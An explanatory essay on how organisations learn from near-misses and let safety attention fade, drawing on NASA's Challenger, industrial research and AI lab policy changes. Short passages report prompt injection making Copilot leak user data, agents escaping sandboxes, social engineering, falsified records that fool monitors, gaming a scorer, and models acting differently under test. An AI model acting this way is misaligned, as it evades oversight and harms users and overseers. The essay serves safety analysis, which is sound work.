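The critics tested the method on random data in which nobody learned anything, and it usually found strong evidence of learning. When they applied it to real liver transplant records, the apparent learning was only about half as large as in the random data. Using a better method on about 111,600 transplants, they found no sign that hospitals did better after a patient died within a day of surgery. The next patient was slightly more likely to die, perhaps because the hospital was going through a bad period.

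As the critics acknowledge, this does not refute Madsen and Desai, whose study differed in some details from the version the critics tested. Transplants are also unlike rocket launches, because a hospital expects some patients to die and rarely stops all its work when one does. The launch study is best treated as suggestive. It covers only success and failure, so it can't directly show what organisations learn from near-misses. A history that lists only successful and failed launches can make a rocket with many near-misses look more reliable than a sound one that failed once.

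Stronger claims about near-misses need the same caution. In a passage quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen wrote that multiple near-misses came before every disaster and business crisis they had studied in seven years, and that most were ignored or misread. But someone who starts with disasters and looks backwards will nearly always find warning signs. To judge how well near-misses predict disaster, you also need to know how often they happen in organisations that never have one.

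Near-misses are hard to count because staff don't always report them. Madsen examined two decades of problems on NASA's unmanned flights and found that people were less likely to report near-misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). So when reported near-misses fall, an organisation may have become safer or may have become worse at noticing them.

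### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a series of near-misses can gradually change what an organisation considers safe. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas inside. The rings were not supposed to burn, but the gas burned one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. NASA kept flying because the shuttle had landed safely, each joint had a second ring as a backup, and tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal. When burned rings turned up on later flights, engineers compared them with the earlier damage, which they had already accepted, rather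 than with the original design.

On one flight a ring had burned a third of the way through, and officials took this to mean that they had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design called for no burning at all, so any burning meant that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood it.

The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. They had little data to prove it, and by then NASA was used to flying with damaged O-rings. Managers approved the launch.

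In Vaughan's account, nobody had to decide to take an enormous risk. As Literary Hub explains it, behaviour that departs from the standard becomes the organisation's norm when people repeat it without a catastrophe. This is harder to prevent than rule-breaking, because people can honestly believe at each step they are following the rules.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea of normalisation of deviance to AI. Willison discussed Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025) and shared his concern about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. Willison asked whether anyone would care about this weakness until it caused a large and well-publicised loss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes one earlier near-miss, in which testers used an email to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot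 agent reveal a user's sensitive information without the user knowing. Companies that add agents to more products after such warnings, without a reliable defence, are relying on attackers to make little effort.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a lab loses by recording only harm. Suppose a lab doesn't know how dangerous its tests are. It gives even odds to two possibilities:

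- In the low-risk case, 1% of test campaigns end in a serious breach and 5% in a near-miss.
- In the high-risk case, 10% end in a serious breach and 50% in a near-miss.

The lab runs one campaign, which ends in a near-miss. Near-misses are ten times as common in the high-risk case, so the odds of that case should rise from 1:1 to 10:1. The lab should now think its tests are about 91% likely to be high-risk.

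A second lab starts with the same beliefs and sees the same near-miss, but records only "no breach". Campaigns end without a breach 99% of the time in the low-risk case and 90% of the time in the high-risk case, so the second lab lowers its probability for the high-risk case from 50% to about 48%. Its arithmetic is correct, but it left out the near-miss, which was the most important part of the event.

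The difference grows with repetition. The table shows the probability each lab should assign to the high-risk case, assuming one campaign does not affect the next.

| What happened | Lab that records near-misses | Lab that records only breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One campaign with a near-miss | 91% | 48% |
| One quiet campaign | 30% | 48% |
| Ten campaigns, five with near-misses and five quiet | 99.9% | 28% |

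After ten campaigns, the first lab is almost certain that its tests are unsafe, while the second is fairly confident that its own are safe. The shuttle's safe landings gave NASA false confidence in roughly the same way.

The first lab also learns more from a quiet campaign, meaning one with neither a breach nor a near-miss. A quiet campaign lowers its estimate to 30%, because quiet campaigns are much more common when tests are safe. A lab that wants evidence of its own safety therefore has a reason to record near-misses.

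The example depends heavily on the assumption that near-misses are much more common in dangerous conditions. If they happened in 50% of high-risk campaigns and 40% of low-risk ones, a near-miss would raise the estimate only from 50% to about 56%. Real labs don't know these percentages and would have to estimate them from their own records.

### Do these findings apply to AI labs?

Little research deals directly with near-misses in AI development, and recent work mostly argues for collecting reports of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points to aviation, health care and industrial operations, where investigators have enough near-miss reports to study patterns. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes easy ways to report near-misses, protection for people who raise concerns, and a routine for turning reports into new tests and rules. The proposals are sensible,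 but the paper does not test them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses whether each country's incident reporting explicitly covers near-misses, which is more a measure of laws than of what happens inside labs.

Lessons from spaceflight may not carry over to AI, partly because AI systems change so quickly. NASA flew the shuttle for 30 years with much the same design, so damage on one flight was relevant to the next. A lab may replace its best model within months, and the new model may behave differently, so statistics about near-misses can soon be out of date.

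But many near-misses result only partly from the model's behaviour. A gap in a sandbox, an alert that nobody reads or a rule that lets a test continue while staff investigate can outlast several models, and a more capable model may be better at exploiting the same weakness. Labs should probably keep giving full weight to old evidence about how their staff and safeguards respond, even as they discount old evidence about how often a model misbehaves.

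Unlike NASA, labs can repeat a near-miss thousands of times in a more secure environment and see how often it would have ended badly. This could replace much of the guesswork in the worked example, as long as the model behaves as it did the first time. It may behave differently if it can tell that the situation is a test.

A more worrying difference from rocket parts is that an agent may look for a way round a barrier that stops it, and many copies of the same model may share this tendency. The usual view of a near-miss as luck that could go either way next time may therefore understate the danger, because a persistent agent can try many times.

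The research is hard to apply to AI labs mainly because they have no clear standard for normal model behaviour. NASA's engineers knew that gas should not burn the O-rings, even though they later accepted it. In tests of AI models, strange behaviour is common and most of it is harmless. A model may repeat itself, misread an instruction or try a command it has no permission to use without coming any closer to causing harm.

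### The problem of false alarms

A lab that treated every oddity as a near-miss would soon overwhelm its staff. If 1% of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic searched in July had contained something odd, staff would have had about 1,400 transcripts to investigate. Even in health care, where near-misses are more clearly defined, they are 7 to 100 times as common as events that harm patients, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004).

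People also learn from false alarms to ignore real ones. AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, describes how near-misses look like false alarms to most people until something bad happens. Each extra alert that comes to nothing makes people more likely to ignore the next one. Engineers face this problem with fire alarms, where a more sensitive detector catches more fires but also sends people outside more often for burnt toast. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) mentions models that help to set alert thresholds.

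Ignoring all minor events is also unsafe. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports risk analysts' warning that organisations can mistake near-misses for successes and so search less for improvements. Events that look routine are the easiest to dismiss this way.

Labs can instead rank near-misses by how many safeguards were left. Suppose four safeguards protect another company from an agent under test: the model's training not to attack real systems, the sandbox, staff who monitor the test and can stop it, and the company's own security.

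- An agent tries to leave the sandbox and can't. The model's training failed, but the other three safeguards are intact. The lab can count the event and move on.
- An agent gets out, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone. The training and the sandbox both failed, so two safeguards were left. The lab should find the cause before it runs the test again.
- An agent gets into the other company's systems and happens to do no damage. No safeguard was left, and the lab should respond as it would to a harmful breach.

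The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more mathematical version of this. It estimates how likely an event at a power plant was to damage the reactor's core, given the safeguards that still worked. If the probability was at least one in a million, it treats the event as a precursor to an accident. AI labs can't calculate anything so precise, because they have much less data on how often their safeguards fail.

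Current systems for classifying AI incidents mostly describe what an agent did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores how far each agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2 of its scale for loss of control. In one of them, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during a test for AISI. A lab also needs to know what would have stopped an agent from doing more, because one that behaves very badly inside a secure sandbox may be further from causing harm than a milder one that got past the last barrier.

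Counting safeguards also has weaknesses. Three safeguards offer much less protection than they seem to if one flaw can defeat them all. For example, an agent that falsifies its records could mislead both the monitoring software and the people who check that software's alerts. Labs also switch off some safeguards to test for dangerous abilities, so these tests start with fewer than ordinary use does.

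Low-ranked events still matter in large numbers. One failed attempt to leave a sandbox may mean little, but in the worked example, a rise from 5% to 50% of test campaigns with such attempts suggests that the danger has grown. Software can count these attempts, which leaves staff free to investigate the few events that came close to causing harm.

A lab can also rank an event too low if it misjudges how far the agent got, as OpenAI did when it misread some of its earlier alerts. It would be safer to assume that an unexplained attempt succeeded until the logs show that it failed.

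## Why does attention to safety fade between incidents?

A lab that tightens its safeguards after a near-miss then has to maintain them. This takes constant work, and when the work succeeds, there is no incident to show that it was needed. Researchers who studied factories, ferries and drug companies found that such work can shrink without anybody deciding that safety matters less. Their explanations fit much of what has happened at AI labs since 2023, although much of the evidence comes from leaks or from the labs themselves.

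### Why skipping upkeep pays at first

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, the management researchers Repenning and Sterman (2001) used more than a dozen case studies, from industries such as cars, oil and semiconductors, to examine why companies so often abandon improvements that work. Staff can spend an hour either producing something or maintaining the equipment and skills they need to produce it. Cutting maintenance frees time immediately, and machines take months to wear out, so the manager gets a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs.

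An example shows how long this period can last. Suppose a team works 100 hours a week, 80 on output and 20 on upkeep, and the upkeep is just enough to keep it fully effective. Each hour of output work produces one unit, so the team makes 80 units a week. Then it moves all 100 hours to output. Without upkeep, its effectiveness falls by 5% a month, so after *n* months it makes 100 × 0.95ⁿ units a week.

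| Months without upkeep | Weekly output | Change from the original 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +20 |
| 1 | 95 | +15 |
| 2 | 90.3 | +10.3 |
| 3 | 85.7 | +5.7 |
| 4 | 81.5 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 77.4 | −2.6 |
| 12 | 54 | −26 |

Output jumps from 80 to 100 and falls below 80 only in the fifth month. The team's total output since the change stays above what it would have been at a steady 80 for about nine months, because the later losses take time to cancel the early gains. A manager who changes jobs within that time leaves with a good record.

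If the team restores its 20 hours of upkeep after five months, its output immediately drops by another fifth, to about 62 units, because it has only 80 hours left for output at 77.4% effectiveness. Twenty hours would also only stop the decline, so the team would need to spend even more on upkeep to recover what it had lost.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, went through a slump of this kind when it began a maintenance programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The managers persisted because they had played a simulation game that prepared them for early losses, and pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

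Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from cutting upkeep. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager presses staff for output worth six extra hours per person each week. The staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the higher output, credits it all to effort and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. A lab could make the same mistake if it halved the time for safety tests, saw no disaster and concluded that the tests had been too long.

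Promotions reinforce the habit. Repenning and Sterman found that most organisations reward people who rescue troubled projects over those who prevent the trouble. The rescuers rise to senior posts and tend to favour people like themselves. A lab would encourage the same pattern if it celebrated the staff who contained an attack but not those who maintained a sandbox.

*The Capability Trap* notes that the theory began in manufacturing. The problem is worse at labs, where neglect may become visible only through an incident. A factory that neglects its machines eventually produces less, so its manager can see that something is wrong, but a lab that stops reading its logs can train and sell models as fast as before. The grace period can therefore last for years.

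Success can also lead to renewed neglect. At the chemicals company Du Pont, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that joined a similar programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants may have differed in other ways, but the programme looked worth keeping. A member of the team behind it warned that once there were fewer problems, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cuts later weakened the programme.

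### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

Upkeep can decline across an organisation even if no single manager cuts much. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described a workplace as having three limits. Past one the company fails financially, past another the staff have more work than they can accept, and past the third the operation is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

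This helps explain why the small departures from standards that Vaughan described at NASA tend to add up. If people changed their routines at random, some changes would make the work safer and others more dangerous. Under steady pressure to save money and effort, most of the changes that last are ones that save either one.

People often can't see the drift because hazardous operations have several layers of protection. If one layer weakens, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How much risk one person can safely take depends on whether people in other departments have maintained their layers. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, to decisions about the ship, harbour, cargo, passengers and timetables. Different people had made these decisions at different times, each trying to run one part of the business efficiently.

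Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the last mistake before such an accident, another mistake would very likely have caused one later. A lab that only closes the route its agents used to escape a sandbox may therefore do little about the pressures that weakened the sandbox.

Safety campaigns push people away from the limit of safe operation, but in Rasmussen's view they work only while they continue. An incident probably works similarly. It creates strong pressure for caution for a few weeks or months, while the pressure to save time and money is constant. Rasmussen thought it more promising to show staff where the limit lies and let them practise working near it.

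Much of Rasmussen's evidence came from accident investigations, so it has the same weakness as near-miss research that starts from disasters. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. This is a useful check that the theory is consistent, but it can't show that real companies behave that way, because the simulation was built on the theory.

### Swings between safety and innovation

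Serious accidents interrupt the drift away from safety. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argued that organisations swing between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. They developed the idea from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies.

Of the 146 companies in the study, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such an error can force a company to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label. After their errors, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials, but this caution declined over time. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported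 the idea that a company can be equally good at safety and a competing goal.

The researchers list several reasons for the decline, including staff turnover, reorganisation, new leaders and pressure from investors. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro calls complacency the most common. After a long period without a serious error, people come to see old warning signs as normal and return to launching products and cutting costs.

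Patents and trials are indirect measures of what a company's leaders care about, and they can change for other reasons. After a serious error, a regulator may demand more tests and the company may have less money for new research. The company might later do fewer tests because it has finished the ones it needed. But the pattern appears across so many companies that it is reasonable to expect some fading at AI labs too. Labs moved resources to safety in late 2026, which fits the initial rise in attention, but it is too early to look for the later decline.

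The cases from 2023 to early 2026 are a better test of drift than of these swings, because labs dropped or weakened several safety commitments without first having a serious accident whose lessons could fade.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. In May 2024 both resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

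Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Leike had direct knowledge, but he was leaving after a disagreement with OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check either account.

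The promise covered a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share could shrink even if OpenAI kept its word. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. OpenAI also set no public schedule within the four years, which made the commitment easy to postpone because it could refuse a request in any given month without clearly breaking the promise.

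OpenAI replied that it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. A good argument for this is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model are more likely to influence it than those whose work stays outside the launch process, as happened before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A separate safety team has a leader who can defend its budget and complain when it falls short. Once its members are spread among other groups, each group's manager can take a little of their time for a product deadline, and nobody sees the total. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and reassigned the members, which OpenAI described as routine reorganisation. OpenAI could address this concern by publishing how much staff time and computing power safety research receives each year.

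### Less time for tests before release

Reports of shortened testing also come mainly from leaks. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with months for GPT-4. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

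OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Software can run in one night tests that once took people weeks, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of thoroughness. But automated tests cover only the problems somebody has thought to include. If that GPT-4 tester was right, people also need time to notice problems nobody planned to look for, and a tight deadline cuts that time first.

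Short tests can also lead to more short tests. A team that spends a week testing a model will usually find fewer problems than one that spends two months, so its report makes the model look safer. If the launch then goes well, managers have another reason to keep the next test short. A lab could check how much its short tests miss by continuing to test some models after release and counting any new serious problems.

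### Rules that labs can loosen

Some of the best evidence of drift comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of the evaluations had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company said the risk was minimal and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

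Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That month, it also amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. An earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence.

Both changes are defensible, because rushed evaluations can be worse than late ones and it is very difficult to stop a skilled employee with authorised access. But in both cases Anthropic moved the rule closer to what it was able to do, and Rasmussen thought organisations approach the limit of safe operation through a series of such reasonable adjustments. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the changes, since a lab that disclosed nothing would look more consistent.

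Other clauses let a lab loosen its safety requirements because of what its rivals do. Under a clause OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it may adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic had a similar clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act in such a case.

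These clauses are meant to keep careful labs from losing the lead to careless ones, but they also make every lab's standard depend partly on the least careful competitor. OpenAI's promise to keep its standard above its rivals' limits the damage, but its standard can still fall as theirs do.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little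 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI, compared the old policy with the new one. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No commitment to pause |
| Rivals | Start with strict safeguards and relax them if rivals do not match them | Start lower and add safeguards if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
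| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Show that risks are acceptable | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Adds a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective measure if it could do so at a similar cost, so competition could raise standards as well as lower them.

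Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Governments had acted slowly, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it had found capability thresholds much harder to judge than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but these results alone were not strong evidence that the risk was high. This difficulty poses a problem for Rasmussen's advice to make the limit visible, since Anthropic had tried to do that and often could not tell whether its models had crossed the limit.

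The old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. A lab under such a rule might follow it to the letter while persuading itself that each new model fell just short of the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the company's rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version made people in many departments cooperate on the ASL-3 safeguards. When they turned to ASL-4, the next level, the "urgency and focus" were gone. The goals seemed daunting and abstract, and he saw no plausible way to reach them in time without slowing AI development enormously.

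His account suggests that staff lost momentum because the next target seemed out of reach, not because they had become complacent after a quiet period or simply run out of time. The older theories do not stress this cause. A lab may keep up its efforts better with several demanding but achievable steps than with one distant standard.

Karnofsky also worries that the focus on protecting weights led Anthropic to neglect less glamorous security work. This resembles the upkeep problem, except that one safety project was competing with another. Anthropic later found thousands of flaws in its internal systems, which is weak evidence for his concern.

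Critics saw the rewritten policy as a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had relied on it when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he could not recall hearing such promises and that he had expected the policy to change a lot, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Outsiders can't check what employees said in private, but the published wording gave readers good reason to expect a pause.

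Williams and Freund first saw the change as rather negative but later became more positive, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They still thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

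Anthropic's caution hasn't simply declined since then. In April it added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause, and it held back Mythos until June. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a roadmap goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build a system that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme do. Anthropic graded this goal itself, but the result suggests that a public target can sustain work even when there is no penalty for missing it.

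The old pledge was meant for the harder case where the company's leaders wanted to continue and the rule required them to stop. Voluntary delays by leaders who already favour caution don't show what would happen in that case.

### The resignations of early 2026

Some staff were unhappy before the rewrite. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse the company of a particular safety failure. Two days later Zoë Hitzig wrote in The New York Times that she had resigned as a researcher at OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

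Both statements are public and first-hand, so they are easier to assess than anonymous leaks, but they are still weak evidence that safety standards are falling. Hitzig objected mainly to a business model, and Sharma's letter was too general to test. People who resign publicly are also likely to be more dissatisfied than their colleagues, while those who stay may have reasons to keep quiet.

Amodei's remarks are better evidence that commercial pressure was strong. A week before the rewrite, he acknowledged that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). A chief executive gains little by inventing such a problem, but his admission doesn't show what the company gave up because of the pressure.

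Resignations can also cause attention to safety to fade. When experienced people leave, fewer people at the lab remember why it adopted a rule, and newcomers may see only the delay the rule causes. The lab may also lose the people most likely to object to dropping the rule. The loss to the industry can be smaller, because safety researchers often move to another lab. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

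### Does a lab that falls behind lose influence?

The labs' most important defence is that a careful lab must stay near the front of the field. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that the world might treat a pause by one lab as a false alarm, since nobody can yet prove that the most serious risks are high. He wants safety measures to reduce risk as much as possible relative to their commercial cost, and thinks that expensive rules with small benefits turn people against safety work.

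This is partly true, since a lab needs advanced models to study how they fail, and other companies do copy a leading lab. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and those frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

A lab can use the same argument against almost any delay, because a competitor is nearly always close behind. The argument also grows more persuasive as the race speeds up, which is when safety work most needs time. People who make this argument may also profit when their lab stays ahead, as another commenter on LessWrong pointed out about Anthropic's leaders. A lab could make the argument easier to test by announcing in advance how much of its lead it would give up for a specified safety problem.

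Influence also depends on trust. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported growing criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. Some of the people who might have defended Anthropic's judgement no longer trusted its commitments. If a lab breaks a promise in order to keep up with competitors, fewer people may believe its next warning.

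## What keeps safety work going when no incident is in the news?

Safety work tends to last longer when someone outside the lab keeps asking for it, because labs find it hard to sustain on their own. The aviation and nuclear industries each set up organisations to collect reports of near-misses, even in years without major accidents, after an accident that repeated an earlier near-miss elsewhere. AI labs are now legally required to report some incidents, but near-misses mostly come to light through voluntary schemes that a lab can end.

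### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Washington's Dulles airport, misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United's safety programme warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

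The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to handle the reports, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It works in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of something unsafe, often their own mistake.
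2. Analysts read the report, sometimes phone for details, and alert the FAA or others if the hazard is urgent.
3. They remove identifying details and return the part of the form that carries the person's name, which serves as proof of filing.
4. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database.

If the FAA later finds that someone who filed a report broke a rule, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided the mistake was unintentional and they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or people with another recent violation. The FAA pays for the reporting system but does not learn who sent an ordinary report.

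NASA's reporting system has received roughly two million reports over 50 years, continuing through many periods without a major crash. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. US airline accidents became much rarer over those decades, but aircraft, warning systems and training improved too. The report totals also don't measure how common each hazard is, because the promise of leniency especially encourages people to report broken rules.

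NASA can't make anyone act on an ASRS report. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, several US pilots complained through ASRS that the aircraft had unexpectedly pitched nose-down or that its manual was inadequate. Some of the nose-down movements probably had a different cause from the crash. Even with these complaints in the system, regulators grounded the MAX only after a second one crashed in March 2019.

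### How nuclear plants inspect one another

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 also had a forerunner. A relief valve stuck open, operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had made the same mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wanted to send its other customers clearer instructions, but the company had not done so by the time of the accident.

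US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979 and pay for it themselves. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years, and the utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare. INPO also collects reports of unusual events and sends the lessons to every plant, which nobody had done after the near-miss at Davis-Besse.

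A utility can't easily ignore INPO, because the industry's insurer takes INPO's assessments into account and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. Utilities also had a strong interest in each other's safety, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

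Automatic emergency shutdowns at US reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the government also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and utilities saved money each time they avoided a shutdown. AI labs have a weaker financial motive to prevent incidents, because a lab can keep selling its models after an agent leaves its sandbox.

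In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's visits nor government inspections had caught the problem in time. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which helps plant managers speak openly but prevents the public from checking whether the grades are too generous.

Direct competition between AI companies would create a problem for an INPO for AI that the original did not face. Most US utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing an engineer from another utility how they worked. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The labs have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but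 it does not inspect or grade its members.

### What the law requires labs to report

Three sets of rules set deadlines for labs to report serious incidents to public authorities.

| Rule | Main triggers | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency officials, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
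| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a breach, 15 for most serious harm, 2 for the most severe cases | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

The EU's two-day and 15-day reporting limits come from the code of practice, which companies choose to sign. Fortune (2026) attributes them to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but that article only requires reports "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

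These duties have a large advantage over voluntary promises because a lab can't end them when public interest fades. Public money pays the officials who receive the reports, so their income doesn't depend on a lab's goodwill. However, the lab first decides whether an event must be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company analyses each incident to determine whether it meets the legal criteria for reporting. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is little for a lab the size of OpenAI.

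The public sees very little of what labs report. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. The EU reports go only to officials. Confidentiality makes sense while a security flaw is unfixed, but it also keeps other labs from learning from near-misses. The same thing happened in 1974, when United warned all its pilots after a near-miss but the warning didn't reach anyone at TWA.

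Most near-misses fall outside the rules. Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so under California's SB 53 it would probably count only as deception of the developer, and even that is open to dispute. The agents did try to fool an automated scorer, but the state would also have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI's framework defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition in June 2025. It would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version is much closer to California's.

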